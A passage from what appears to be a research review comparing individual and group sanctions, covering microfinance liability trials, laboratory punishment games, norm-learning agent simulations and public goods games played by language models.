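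The clearest benefit of individual liability was in membership, which most laboratory experiments cannot measure because players cannot leave. By the end, 37 of the original centres had closed, compared with 26 of the converted ones. New members of converted centres also reported less difficulty making payments than new members elsewhere, which suggests that group liability had put off reliable borrowers. But some women seem to have valued covering for each other. After their own centre converted, existing members became somewhat more likely to borrow from a rival lender if it offered group liability.

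### Opening centres in new villages

The second trial covered 124 villages that the bank was considering expanding into between 2005 and 2007. Giné and Karlan assigned 43 to group liability, 41 to individual liability and 40 to a phased contract, under which members were liable for one another only during the first loan. They found no significant difference in default in repayment records up to May 2008.

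The bank opened centres in 27 of the group-liability villages, 23 of the individual-liability villages and 18 of the phased ones. In some areas, credit officers were reportedly unwilling to lend without guarantors. However, the gap between group and individual liability could easily be due to chance, and the gap for the phased contract was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

These choices also weaken the result on default. If officers opened individual-liability centres only where they trusted the borrowers, default there would be lower than the contract alone would make it. Officers also spent about 90 minutes a week more on collecting repayments at each individual-liability centre, a large increase given the average of 108 minutes, so group liability may have saved the bank some work in the new villages.

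### How much pressure remained

Neither trial compared a group sanction with a purely private one. Women under individual liability still made their payments in front of their neighbours, so they could lose their reputation, and any informal loans that depended on it, if they defaulted. They also needed a good record to get larger loans from the bank.

The group sanction was already mild before the first trial, because the bank was giving new loans to members in good standing while others in their group were in default. A lender that cut off the whole group after a default might see a larger change when it switched to individual liability. The conversion also moved shared savings into members' own accounts, which may have affected how much they borrowed.

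Some borrowers may have responded differently from the average. After conversion, default rose among women with weaker ties to the rest of their centre, relative to those with stronger ties. One explanation is that women with weaker ties had less of a reputation to protect once the formal liability was gone.

### Safe and risky projects in Lima

A borrower can repay reliably by avoiding every risk, including the profitable ones. *Microfinance Games* (Giné, Jakiela and colleagues, 2010) studied this choice with 493 owners and employees of small businesses at a market in Lima. In each round, a player borrowed 100 points and picked a project. The safe project returned 200 points, and the risky one returned either 600 or nothing, with equal probability. A player who got nothing could not repay.

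Under joint liability, players formed pairs, and a player whose project succeeded repaid both loans if the partner's failed. The loans went unpaid only if both projects failed. In half of the versions, players who defaulted had to sit out the remaining rounds. The results for the first six rounds were:

| Version | Risky choices | Loans repaid | Risky choices, with exclusion | Loans repaid, with exclusion |
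|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual liability | 61% | 68% | 34% | 82% |
| Joint liability | 63% | 88% | 49% | 94% |
| Joint, partner's choice revealed afterwards | 61% | 90% | 47% | 95% |
| Joint, partners could talk | 68% | 87% | 58% | 91% |
| Joint, players chose partners and could talk | 69% | 89% | 53% | 94% |

The last two columns cover only players who were still in the game. Excluding defaulters, which is an individual sanction when each player has a separate loan, made players much more cautious. Joint liability reversed part of this effect, because a partner's success could now save a player from exclusion. Letting players see their partner's choices did little to reduce risk-taking, and letting them talk increased it.

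The risky project returned 300 points on average, 100 more than the safe one, so output rose when players chose it more often. By a rough calculation that counts excluded players as producing nothing, output exceeded the money lent by about 95 points per player per round under individual liability with exclusion, and by about 133 under basic joint liability with exclusion. About two-thirds of this 38-point difference came from players staying in the game, and the rest from their choosing the risky project more often. These results depend on the payoffs that the experimenters chose. If the risky project had paid 300 points instead of 600 when it succeeded, each switch to it would have lowered average output by 50 points.

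### Cautious borrowers with bold partners

Joint liability affected the most cautious players differently from the others. Giné and colleagues defined these players as those who had chosen the risky project in no more than 40 per cent of rounds under individual liability without exclusion. Letting partners talk raised risky choices by 19 percentage points among them, and by about 4 to 6 points among the others. Cautious players also took more risks with a bolder partner, but bold players did not become more careful with a cautious one.

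The payoffs explain why. If the partner takes the risky project, a player who chooses the safe one gets 100 points half the time and nothing the other half, when the partner's debt uses up the whole profit. A player who chooses the risky project also gets nothing half the time, but otherwise gets 400 or 500. Without exclusion, even the most risk-averse player should therefore choose the risky project. As in the Colombian mining game, a partner's choice can make the apparently cautious option a poor one.

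Choosing partners gave cautious players some protection. It lowered their risky choices by about 10 points in games without exclusion, and in games with exclusion they tended to pair up with one another. Their behaviour in the individual games predicted this pairing, but their answers to a hypothetical question about lotteries did not. This is a reason to be careful with studies, such as the office game, that classify people's risk attitudes by questionnaire.

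In Lima, sharing losses led players to take more risks, but they could not veto a partner's project. Guarantors with a veto might block profitable risks, because they pay when a colleague fails and earn nothing extra when the colleague succeeds. In the first Philippine trial, converted and unconverted centres did not differ significantly in type of business, weekly sales or variation in sales, though Giné and Karlan regard these as rough measures of risk.

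A trial in rural Mongolia found that access to joint-liability loans increased entrepreneurship among women but did not raise household income or working hours. According to VoxDev's *By allowing risk sharing, joint-liability lending can foster entrepreneurship among microcredit borrowers*, having a risky project also deterred people less from borrowing under joint liability than under individual liability. Repayment was similar under both, but Giné and Karlan point out that the individual loans required collateral and that borrowers repaid them at a branch instead of a group meeting.

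### Who actually repaid?

Almost all of the extra repayment in Lima came from partners covering for each other. Without exclusion, players chose the risky project about equally often under individual and basic joint liability, so about three projects in ten failed under both. Yet joint liability cut the share of unpaid loans from 32 to 12 per cent. A lender would see better compliance, although borrowers were no more careful. *The Dynamics of Cooperation in Group Lending* (2010) reports another experiment in which joint liability similarly improved repayment, but participants chose higher effort under individual contracts.

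This makes the Philippine result more favourable to individual liability than it first appears. In the unconverted centres, other members covered some missed payments, so those payments did not count as defaults. Ending the duty to contribute should therefore have raised default even if every borrower behaved as before, but default did not clearly rise. The women may have managed their own loans better or kept helping one another by choice, or the bank may have pressed them harder.

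### When default is bad luck

A borrower may default because she falls ill or her business fails, so a missed payment, unlike speeding or lying about taxes, is not always a violation. Varian shows that a lender benefits if group members insure one another against misfortunes it cannot observe, but loses if they insure one another against the results it uses to reward effort.

Such insurance can fail when the losses are large. Rigol, Roth and Torres (2025), in *Default Contagion in Group Lending*, used unexpected deaths among borrowers to show that one member's default can spread to the rest of the group. A woman who can repay her own loan but not the other members' may repay nothing if she expects the bank to stop lending to her anyway.

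Giné and Karlan describe an extreme case in India, where a Muslim organisation issued a religious ruling that forced Muslims to default. Afterwards, the repayment rate was either zero or 100 per cent in 80 per cent of credit groups, but in only 20 per cent of neighbourhoods. This suggests that default spread because of liability within the group, and not just local pressure. There may have been no shock on this scale during the Philippine trials, so they are weak evidence of how either contract performs in a crisis.

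A VoxDev review of the evidence (2024) concludes that lenders do not need joint liability to achieve high repayment. In *Microfinance*, Cai, Meki and colleagues (2025) warn against looking for one ideal contract, because loans differ in many other ways.

Uras, Carli and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving Joint Liability Contracts*, propose keeping joint liability but offering one member a different interest rate to act as lead borrower. They argue that identical terms for everyone can weaken monitoring and lead members to default together. In their experiment with microfinance clients in urban Bolivia, the different rate increased both monitoring and repayment, especially among people who found joint liability acceptable. An earlier version of the paper (2025) puts the increase in monitoring at 17 to 20 per cent.

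## Punishment of one person by a whole group

Some researchers use the term "group punishment" for cases in which many members of a group jointly penalise the one who broke the norm. This is nearly the reverse of joint liability, under which every member pays for one member's default. Because only the violator suffers, joint punishment of this kind is an individual sanction, even though several people impose it.

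The shared name has caused confusion. *Norms and Sanctions as a Basis for Promoting Cybersecurity Practices*, the paper on the office game, cites an experiment on joint punishment to support group sanctions, which penalize every player in that game. Joint punishment does not penalize members who comply, so the experiment does not test the weakened deterrence and harm to innocent people that make group sanctions controversial.

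### One, two or three punishers

In that experiment, people played a public goods game in groups of four (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2012, *Distributed Punishment as a Norm-Signalling Tool*). Each group contained one person, who did not know that the other three players were computer-controlled.

After ten rounds, the experimenters introduced punishment in three of the four conditions, by one, two or all three of the virtual players. The penalty always reduced the person's earnings for the round to zero, so extra punishers did not increase it. Cooperation collapsed without punishment but rose in the other three conditions, and was highest when all three virtual players punished. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the published summary shows cooperation rates only as curves and gives neither a statistical test nor the number of participants.

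A later article, *The norm-signaling effects of group punishment* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2014), compares punishment by a whole group with uncoordinated punishment that imposes the same loss on the target. It reports that the same loss increases later compliance more when people also learn from the punishment what the norm is.

The proposed explanation is that one person who punishes a colleague may be acting out of spite or self-interest, whereas a target punished by three people is more likely to conclude that they are defending a norm they all share. Work on paid punishers supports the idea that motives matter. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when outsiders were paid to punish, the people they punished contributed less to others afterwards.

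The effect of three punishers has other possible explanations. A player who has faced three punishers may expect punishment to be more reliable in future, or may infer that all three colleagues are contributing and follow their example. The experiment held the financial loss constant but not these expectations. Asking players what they expected their colleagues to do next would help separate the explanations.

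### How a simulated agent learns that a norm matters

Villatoro's group also built software agents that respond to norms as well as to payoffs. *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2011) uses these agents to compare a penalty alone with a penalty and a message, such as a reproach for breaking the norm.

An agent first has to recognise that a norm exists. This requires at least two messages from agents who have themselves cooperated, and ten observed actions that comply with the norm or defend it. From then on, the agent keeps a score between 0 and 1 for the norm's salience, meaning how important the norm seems to be in its group. The score rises and falls with what the agent does and observes:

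| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent itself complies or violates | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| Another agent complies | +0.33 |
| A violation goes unpunished | −0.66 |
| A bare penalty | +0.33 |
| A penalty with a message | +0.99 |
| An explicit reminder of the norm | +0.99 |

The model adds up the weights of all the events in a round and scales the total by the number of neighbours an agent has. Higher salience makes the agent more likely to cooperate. A second, self-interested drive also makes cooperation more likely if it has recently brought good payoffs. The two drives can conflict, and an agent for whom the norm is highly salient may keep complying for a while after violation has become profitable.

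With these weights, three penalties without a message raise salience as much as one penalty with a message. In such a model, three punishers can therefore be more persuasive than one even if the total loss is the same. When Villatoro and colleagues repeated their 2012 experiment with agents of this kind, the results resembled those for people, but the number of punishers mattered less. They suggest that people also notice when the whole group is against them, which the agents could not do.

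Some agents had no concept of norms and simply learned which actions benefited them. With three punishers, these agents cooperated nearly as much as people did. The threatened loss may therefore have caused most of the cooperation, and the message a smaller part.

The simulations show that the explanation is coherent, but they are weak evidence that it is true. The researchers chose weights that make a message count three times as much as a penalty alone, and tuned them using data from experiments with people. One would therefore expect the simulations to show some advantage for messages and some resemblance to human behaviour.

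### Fewer and smaller penalties

The 2011 simulation gives a better indication of how much that advantage could matter. Pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent facing a cooperative partner earned 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. The cooperative partner could then penalise the defector. Defection is unprofitable only if such partners impose a penalty of 3 more than two-thirds of the time, or a penalty of 5 more than 40 per cent of the time. Penalties of 3 without a message failed to establish cooperation, but penalties of 3 with a message succeeded, provided that at least ten agents held the norm from the start.

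In some runs the agents also adjusted the size of their penalties. They raised it by 0.1 when defectors were numerous and their number was not falling, and otherwise lowered it by 0.1. The averages per time step were:

| Type of penalty | Number imposed | Average size | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare, fixed size | 4.87 | 5.00 | 24.4 |
| Bare, adjusted | 2.11 | 5.16 | 10.9 |
| With a message, fixed size | 1.59 | 5.00 | 7.9 |
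| With a message, adjusted | 1.16 | 3.70 | 4.3 |

The rows for penalties with a message include a few penalties without one, imposed by agents that had not yet recognised the norm. With the penalty size fixed, adding a message cut the total cost by about two-thirds. Villatoro and colleagues call this a 32 per cent reduction in their text, but their figures show the cost falling to 32 per cent of its earlier level. Adding messages and also adjusting the penalty size cut the cost by 82 per cent.

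Adjusting the size of bare penalties cut their cost by more than half, but only because agents imposed them less often. Their average size did not fall, because agents reduced them as cooperation spread, then had to raise them once defection became profitable again. Salient norms dampened this cycle, since agents did not defect as soon as it was profitable.

Salient norms also helped populations to stay cooperative when free riders joined. Populations that used messages kept cooperation high after 200 free riders joined, while 100 were enough to destroy cooperation where penalties came without messages. These results do not show whether agents would be willing to enforce norms, because the agents ignored their own costs when deciding whether to penalise somebody.

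### Punishment with a message among people

In *Punish and Voice* (2013), Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues tested punishment and messages, separately and together, on 144 students in Valencia. The students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 units to keep or contribute in each round. In rounds 11 to 20, a third of the groups could punish, a third could send messages and a third could do both. A punishment point cost the sender 1 unit and the target 3. A message named the amount that people should contribute and gave one of three reasons: everyone would be better off, it was the right thing to do, or the recipient would face consequences otherwise.

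| Average contribution | Punishment only | Messages only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–10, neither available | 6.25 | 8.33 | 8.23 |
| Rounds 16–20 | 10.65 | 9.90 | 14.46 |
| Rounds 21–30, neither available | 3.75 | 5.05 | 9.08 |

In rounds 16 to 20, groups that could punish and send messages contributed 36 per cent more than groups that could only punish, but about half of that gap existed before the treatments began. Contributions rose from their starting levels by 6.2 units in groups with both options and by 4.4 units in groups with punishment alone. With only twelve groups in each treatment, this difference of 1.8 units is modest evidence that messages make punishment more effective.

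The evidence that messages reduced the cost of enforcement is much clearer. Members assigned an average of 1.24 punishment points when they could only punish and 0.16 when they could also send messages (p = 0.0005). Each point destroyed 4 units in total, so penalties cost each member about 5 units per round in the first case and 0.65 in the second. Earnings in rounds 11 to 20 were 31 per cent higher in groups that could use both messages and punishment than in groups that could only punish. Only the groups that could use both earned more in those rounds than in the first ten.

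In rounds 11 to 15, groups that could only send messages contributed about as much as groups that could also punish, and fell behind only later. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that communication establishes cooperation and punishment maintains it. This may help to explain why a message without a penalty worked so well in the Mind Game experiment by Xiao and colleagues. In that experiment, the threat to penalise everyone made people regard lying as less acceptable and expect less of it from others, but the message alone changed these views by a similar amount. A penalty on a whole group can therefore signal a norm too, although an enforcer may be able to send the same signal without penalising anyone.

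Two earlier experiments that Andrighetto and colleagues discuss were less favourable to the combination. Charles Noussair and Steven Tucker let players express disapproval by giving one another points with no financial effect. Combining these points with fines raised cooperation more than either alone, but punishment still reduced the group's earnings. Marco Janssen and colleagues found that cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment. Their players could talk at length, so they may have needed penalties less.

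In Valencia, after the groups with both tools lost them, their contributions stayed slightly above their starting level in the last ten rounds, while contributions in the other groups fell well below theirs. *What makes a sanction “stick”?* (2012) similarly reports that cooperation fell less after a system of expressed disapproval ended than after a system of fines ended. These results matter to an enforcer who cannot keep watching, though neither experiment tested whether the number of people who disapprove makes a difference.

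### When a group must agree before it punishes

The virtual players in the 2012 experiment punished together because the experimenters had programmed them to, but real colleagues have to agree first. Van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues (2014) measured the effect of this requirement in *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game*, using 184 students in changing groups of four.

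A penalty took 6 points from its target and 2 from its sender. In some sessions, each player's decision took effect on its own. In others, a penalty took effect only if at least two of the target's three colleagues chose it, and in the rest only if all three did. A player who kept all 20 points instead of contributing them gained 12, so one colleague could remove half of that gain and two could remove all of it.

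When at least one player wanted to punish someone, the group failed to reach the required agreement 58 per cent of the time under the majority rule and 81 per cent of the time under the unanimity rule. Contributions were highest when individuals could punish alone, lower under the majority rule and lowest under the unanimity rule. This ranking is uncertain because the differences are no longer statistically significant in the most cautious analysis, which allows for similarities among players in the same session.

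Voting protected people who had complied. A quarter of all attempted punishments were aimed at players who had contributed at least as much as the average of the others, and the majority rule blocked 91 per cent of these. But when only one colleague wanted to punish a player, the vote failed and the player never learned that anybody had objected.

An earlier experiment by Marco Casari and Luigi Luini, which van Miltenburg and colleagues describe, had the opposite result. Members of five-person groups contributed more when punishing someone required at least two of the other four members than when one could punish alone. This may be partly because two willing punishers are easier to find among four people than among three. A voting rule should also help more in groups where individuals often punish the wrong people.

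Joint punishment decisions may not help much if the target can retaliate. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) let teams of three discuss and decide together whom to punish. When targets could retaliate, punishment had only modest effects, whether teams or individuals made the decisions.

A voting rule also makes penalties for violators less frequent but larger. By the earlier arithmetic on certainty and size, this should work better for deterring cautious people than for deterring risk seekers. Van Miltenburg and colleagues did not measure risk attitudes, so their results cannot show whether it does.

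### Paying for enforcement in advance

Members can fund an enforcer in advance instead of deciding how to respond to each violation. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, compared this method, called pool punishment, with peer punishment in groups of five. Players could contribute €0.50 to a fund that more than tripled the money, or take a fixed €0.40 and stay out of the game. Before seeing what the others had done, each could also pay €0.50 towards a "police" that fined every free rider €1 for each person who had paid. With peer punishment, players acted afterwards and paid €0.50 for each player they punished.

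Few players paid for the police until contributors who refused to pay were also fined. In groups that had both options, a majority then paid in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared. Fewer players free-rode, but average earnings fell by about a third.

The loss arose because members had to pay for the police even if nobody broke the rule. If all five contributed, each would earn €1.05 per round when nobody spent anything on punishment, but only €0.55 when all five also paid for the police. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the police expensive to see whether people would choose stability over higher earnings. A cheaper police force could have preserved cooperation with a much smaller loss.

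### Four punishers out of ten

*Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025) describes a group of ten students in which no single punisher could deter anyone. Each student could contribute up to 50 cents per round, and the experimenters doubled the total and divided it equally. If the other nine contributed everything, a student who gave nothing earned 90 cents instead of 50. Each punisher fined every low contributor 10 cents, so only four or more punishers could cancel the 40-cent gain.

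Series of groups played the game, each passing on its experience to the next through written advice or returning players. By the last three groups in each series, the number of punishers depended heavily on the price:

| Cost of punishing, per round | Average number who punished |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 |
| 1 cent | 4.2 |
| 2 cents | 1.0 |
| 5 cents | 2.6 |

In all four series where punishment cost 1 cent, it almost disappeared, then recovered to about the level needed for deterrence. At higher prices it did not settle at an effective level, even though one more full contributor was worth 10 cents to every member. Each student could hope that others would pay for the deterrent, and an additional fine was wasted if too few group members joined in.

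When punishment was free, fines could be larger than necessary. With eight punishers, a student who contributed nothing lost 80 cents, twice what deterrence required. Groups that paid 1 cent to punish sometimes earned more in total than groups that punished for free. Because more punishers meant a larger fine, the game provides no evidence that a penalty is more persuasive when more people impose it. The results suggest that joint punishment needs to be very cheap for the people who take part.

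Groups may also settle on a single punisher. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) found that members tacitly left the task to whoever could punish most cheaply or forcefully, even when that person lost money by doing so. This solves the coordination problem, but only one colleague then punishes the target.

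### Backing an individual penalty

An authority that can identify the violator can impose the penalty itself, without requiring members to pay for punishment or agree on each case. It can ask the group only for visible support, such as approving the rule in advance or signing the notice that a violator receives. The penalty applies even if members decline, so the authority avoids the blocked punishments that van Miltenburg and colleagues observed. If members agree, the violator learns that colleagues share the norm, and nobody who complied loses anything.

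None of these experiments tested an authority's fine with and without such support, so the value of the support is a conjecture from results on peers. Support would probably influence the violator less if members received part of the fine or feared the authority, since the violator could then doubt their motives. Support also cannot make up for poor evidence, because colleagues may endorse a penalty against the wrong person.

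The office example that Ajmeri and colleagues use would be a good place to try punishment of one person by a whole group. When Alex misses the deadline for a security patch, the manager could disconnect only his computer, with a note that Bob, Charlie and Dave had all agreed to the deadline. Those three would keep working.

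## Software agents that learn under individual and shared penalties

A software agent that learns by reinforcement tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty after each one, and gradually favours the actions that have scored best. It isn't told why it was penalised, so a penalty works only if it depends clearly enough on what the agent itself did. The agents in CARLOS and ENGMAS instead react to penalties by set rules, and those in the evolutionary models keep one strategy while successful strategies spread.

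### One violator, four penalties

Suppose one of four agents breaks a norm and all four receive −1. The penalty gives the violator a reason to stop, but from this round alone, the other three would rate compliance as low as the violator rates violation. This illustrates what researchers call the credit-assignment problem, the task of working out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared result.

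Under a shared penalty, an agent can better estimate the effect of its own violations by averaging its rewards over many rounds. Suppose that every agent breaks the norm at random in a fifth of rounds, and that each violation lowers every member's reward by 1. An agent's reward then also varies with the other agents' violations. To estimate the effect of its own violations with a standard error of a quarter of the true effect, it needs about 48 rounds in a group of four and 304 in a group of twenty. Under an individual penalty that never misses a violation, it needs to try each action only once. Because the other agents are learning too, the estimate can also go out of date before it is complete.

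A difference reward removes the other agents' influence. It is the group's result minus the result without the agent's action, which is usually calculated by replacing that action with a default, such as compliance. In the example, the group's total is −4 and would have been 0 if the violator had complied, so the violator's difference reward is −4.

| | Shared penalty | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
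| The violator | −1 | −4 |
| Each of the other three | −1 | 0 |

The violator's number is now −4 because it counts the loss to all four members.

This signal, like the deterrent value of a group fine, weakens when the group suffers one fixed penalty however many members violate the norm. If two of the four members violate it, each of them gets a difference reward of 0. If everyone instead loses 1 for each violation, each of the two violators gets −4.

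Difference rewards also require the designer to know what each agent did, or to have a simulation that can replay the round with one action changed. An enforcer with that knowledge could usually have fined the violator alone. Difference rewards are therefore useful for training agents in a simulation, but they do not help an enforcer who sees only the group's total.

### Resentment, peer pressure and caution have to be built in

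People punished for a colleague's violation may resent it, contribute less or put pressure on the colleague. A simple reinforcement learner has none of these reactions unless its designer builds them in. However, if it is penalized after complying, it lowers its estimate of the value of compliance and may violate more often, as a resentful person might. It still does not single out the violator, and it can press another agent to comply only if the designer has given it an action for doing so, such as imposing a fine or sending a message.

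A software agent that learns from its own numerical reward learns nothing from penalties that fall on others. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats this as a basic difference between a numerical reward and a social sanction, since a social sanction shows everyone who sees or hears about it what the norm is.

A learner that compares average rewards is risk-neutral, so other attitudes to risk also have to be built in. One way to make it risk-averse is to have it adjust its estimates twice as far after a worse-than-expected result as after a better-than-expected one. Reversing this ratio makes it risk-seeking.

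The next table uses this rule to show how much a violation must be worth before the agent prefers to violate, under an individual fine of 1 and a group fine of 1. Under the individual fine, the enforcer catches half of all violations. Under the group fine, it always notices when any of the four members has violated, and each of the other three members violates 20 per cent of the time.

| Learner | Individual fine | Group fine |
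|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Risk-seeking | 0.33 | 0.68 |

The two fines deter a risk-neutral learner about equally, but the individual fine deters a cautious learner more and the group fine deters one less. Violating is the risky choice under the individual fine, whereas under the group fine a violator is certain to be fined and a complier risks being fined for someone else's violation. The difference would be smaller if the enforcer sometimes missed violations under the group fine, because both choices would then be risky.

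### Harsher fines in a shared-resource game

Cheang, José and Sichman, in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, simulated five learning players who share a renewable resource. Each can take up to 1,500 units per turn. The stock regrows after every five turns, by at most 3,750 units, which it reaches when the stock is at 25,000. If all five players always took the maximum, they would exhaust a stock of 20,000 in their fourth round. A sixth learning agent, the regulator, sets a consumption limit and a fine for exceeding it, which only the violator pays.

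When the experimenters fixed the severity of the fine, total consumption tended to settle higher under the two harsher settings (2 and 3) than under the two milder ones (0.5 and 1). Letting the regulator choose the severity brought no noticeable gain. Frequent revision of the rules also helped. With a revision every 50 turns, consumption peaked at around 600,000 units per game, then fell by about a third, which Cheang and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The peak was about four-fifths of the 750,000 units that regrowth could supply at most over the thousand turns of a game.

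These figures measure output, not compliance, and come from only ten runs per setting. The five players shared a single policy, the learned rule that turns what a player observes into an action, so a fine on one player changed the behaviour of all five. Because the policy learned from all five players' experience at once, this set-up would understate the trouble that separate learners have with a group fine.

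### Paying agents for unpaid jobs

An older simulation comes closer to comparing a targeted signal with a shared one. Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, placed 100 learning agents on a grid, where each affected its eight neighbours. In one game, agents chose among hunting, foraging, cleaning and guarding a settlement. Cleaning and guarding brought no reward, but without them waste and attacks reduced everybody's food. In the other game, agents could graze a common pasture considerately or greedily, or do unrewarded work that helped the grass grow.

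Agents that learned only from their own payoffs did worst. In the settlement they all became foragers, because hunting yields more than foraging only if enough neighbours hunt at the same time. On the pasture they grazed greedily and destroyed the grass.

Yaman and colleagues then had neighbours reward or fine one another according to their roles. Everyone applied the same schedule of rewards and fines, which a search procedure adjusted over many trials to raise the group's average payoff. These groups came closest to the results of a procedure that assigned every agent's role directly. Other agents learned without sanctions from their neighbours' average payoff, in some versions combined with their own. They did better than the selfish agents but worse than those under sanctions.

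The credit-assignment problem would produce this pattern. A neighbourhood average includes the benefit of an agent's cleaning but mixes it with everything else that affects those neighbours. A payment for cleaning depends much more directly on what the agent does. However, the comparison favours the sanctions, because the search procedure had tuned them to each environment, while the averaging rule was not tuned in a similar way. The shared signal was also a payoff, not a penalty for someone's violation.

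Enforcement was unusually cheap in this model, since each fine went to the agent that imposed it and the group as a whole lost nothing. Agents also had no choice about whether to sanction, so they could not leave the sanctioning to others, a problem known as second-order free riding.

Some individual penalties harm the group much more. Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions (Full)*, simulated players who must work together to defeat increasingly strong enemies. The group punishes players who break its agreed battle rules by denying them new weapons and potions, which leaves everyone weaker in the next battle. Exclusions that grew longer with each repeat offence worked best, partly because punishing a first offence reduced the group's fighting strength only a little. Fixed-length exclusions could be too weak or too strong.

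### An enforcer that adjusts the fines

Dell'Anna and colleagues studied agents with fixed preferences and an enforcer that learns. Their simulated cars drove around a two-lane ring road under a speed limit and a minimum safety distance. The enforcer sanctioned only the driver who broke a norm, and each sanction was between 0 and 3. Some drivers would accept a sanction of up to 2 for breaking each norm, some up to 1, and others none, so a sanction of 3 was enough to deter every type.

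The enforcer's goals were short journey times and few stationary cars, so it did not always aim for full compliance. When traffic fell short of these goals, the enforcer raised or lowered each sanction depending on whether obeying the norm seemed to help. Compliance was therefore a means to task performance, whereas most of the experiments with people measure the two separately or record only compliance.

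Two norms and two traffic conditions gave 256 possible combinations of sanctions. The number of combinations that met the target ranged from 3 to 96 across 12 experiments. The best of six revision methods needed between 2 and 12 revisions on average to find one. In the hardest experiment it needed about 12, while the other five methods needed between 20 and 52.

In the hardest case, a random search that never repeated a combination would need about 63 revisions on average, or a quarter of the number of combinations. Dell'Anna and colleagues put the average at 98.8 per cent of the combinations, but that is the share that fail, so a search would try that many only with the worst possible luck. The best method was about five times as fast as random search, and the weakest was only slightly faster. In the easiest experiment, random search would need about two revisions, which leaves little room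 for improvement.

The names of the driver types, such as "brave" and "cautious", describe how drivers like to drive and how much they will pay to do so. Violators always paid a fine, at most once per norm on each lap, so the experiment does not test drivers' attitudes to an uncertain fine.

### Individual and team pay in simulated organisations

Models of organisations compare how individual and shared incentives affect task performance, although they use pay instead of penalties. In *Interactions between social norms and incentive mechanisms in organizations* (Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall, 2021), four agents each made four yes-or-no decisions. An agent's pay depended on its own performance and on the average performance of the other three, which had a weight of between 0 and 75 per cent. The agents could also put some weight on doing what their colleagues usually did. The simulation covered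 48 combinations of pay, conformity and task complexity, with 300 runs of each.

For agents whose only goal was pay, the pay scheme made no difference when each agent's decisions affected only its own results. When decisions also affected colleagues' results, team pay improved the organisation's performance, and the benefit grew as the tasks became more interdependent. Conformity generally lowered performance, but had little effect when the tasks were most interdependent.

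Before changing a decision, each agent works out what its pay would be if the other agents kept their decisions unchanged. This is equivalent to calculating a difference reward, so the agents do not face the credit-assignment problem. With a team share of 75 per cent, an agent's pay equals the average performance of all four agents, so an agent that cares only about pay makes a change only if it expects the whole organisation to gain. Agents would learn much less from the same scheme if they saw only their pay after all four had acted.

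Team pay can also reduce the weight an agent gives to its own performance. If the agent weights pay and conformity equally, raising the team share of pay from zero to 75 per cent cuts that weight from 0.5 to 0.125. This may be why Khodzhimatov and colleagues recommend individual incentives for simpler tasks, even though they find that the incentive scheme makes no difference when decisions affect only the agent's own results.

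A companion paper, *On the effect of social norms on performance in teams* (Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall, 2021), also finds that team incentives help with highly complex tasks, and that conformity harms performance more when agents share information about more of their tasks. In *Designing organizations for bottom-up task allocation* (Leitner, 2023), agents divide up the tasks themselves. These organisations outperformed conventionally designed ones when the agents thought short-term and the incentives suited this.

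### Language models that can punish one another

Since 2025, several experiments have used language models as players in public goods games. Each model receives the rules and the history of play, then outputs a decision. Its weights do not change between rounds, but the history can change its decisions.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran 15-round games with seven copies of the same model. In each round, an agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to a fund, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another member 1 token or take away 3.

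A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys 4 tokens. Without punishment, the average agent would earn 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. The last column of the table uses this formula, so the difference between that column and actual earnings is a rough estimate of the tokens lost to punishment.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Earnings per round | Earnings without punishment |
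|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 | 43.2 |

Llama contributed five tokens more than GPT-4o but earned less, because punishment destroyed more than four tokens per agent per round. In the single game that o3-mini played at its highest reasoning setting, agents earned 37.0 tokens, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

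All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people in the experiment that this one copies did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that models trained to reason at length cooperated less. The results do not show how much sanctions raised contributions, because the agents chose their group and cooperative agents may have preferred the one with sanctions.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared games with and without punishment, using six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in groups of four. Punishment lowered final-round contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens out of 20. In the benchmark experiments with people, punishment raised them by about 12 tokens.

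Poor targeting may explain part of this. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more. Being punished in one round hardly predicted punishing others in the next, so the punishment was not revenge. Some punishments went unrecorded because the program counted unreadable replies as zero. These models are small, so the result does not show that punishment fails with stronger ones, but it does mean designers cannot assume that peer sanctions will work on software as they do on people.

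### Language models under a manager

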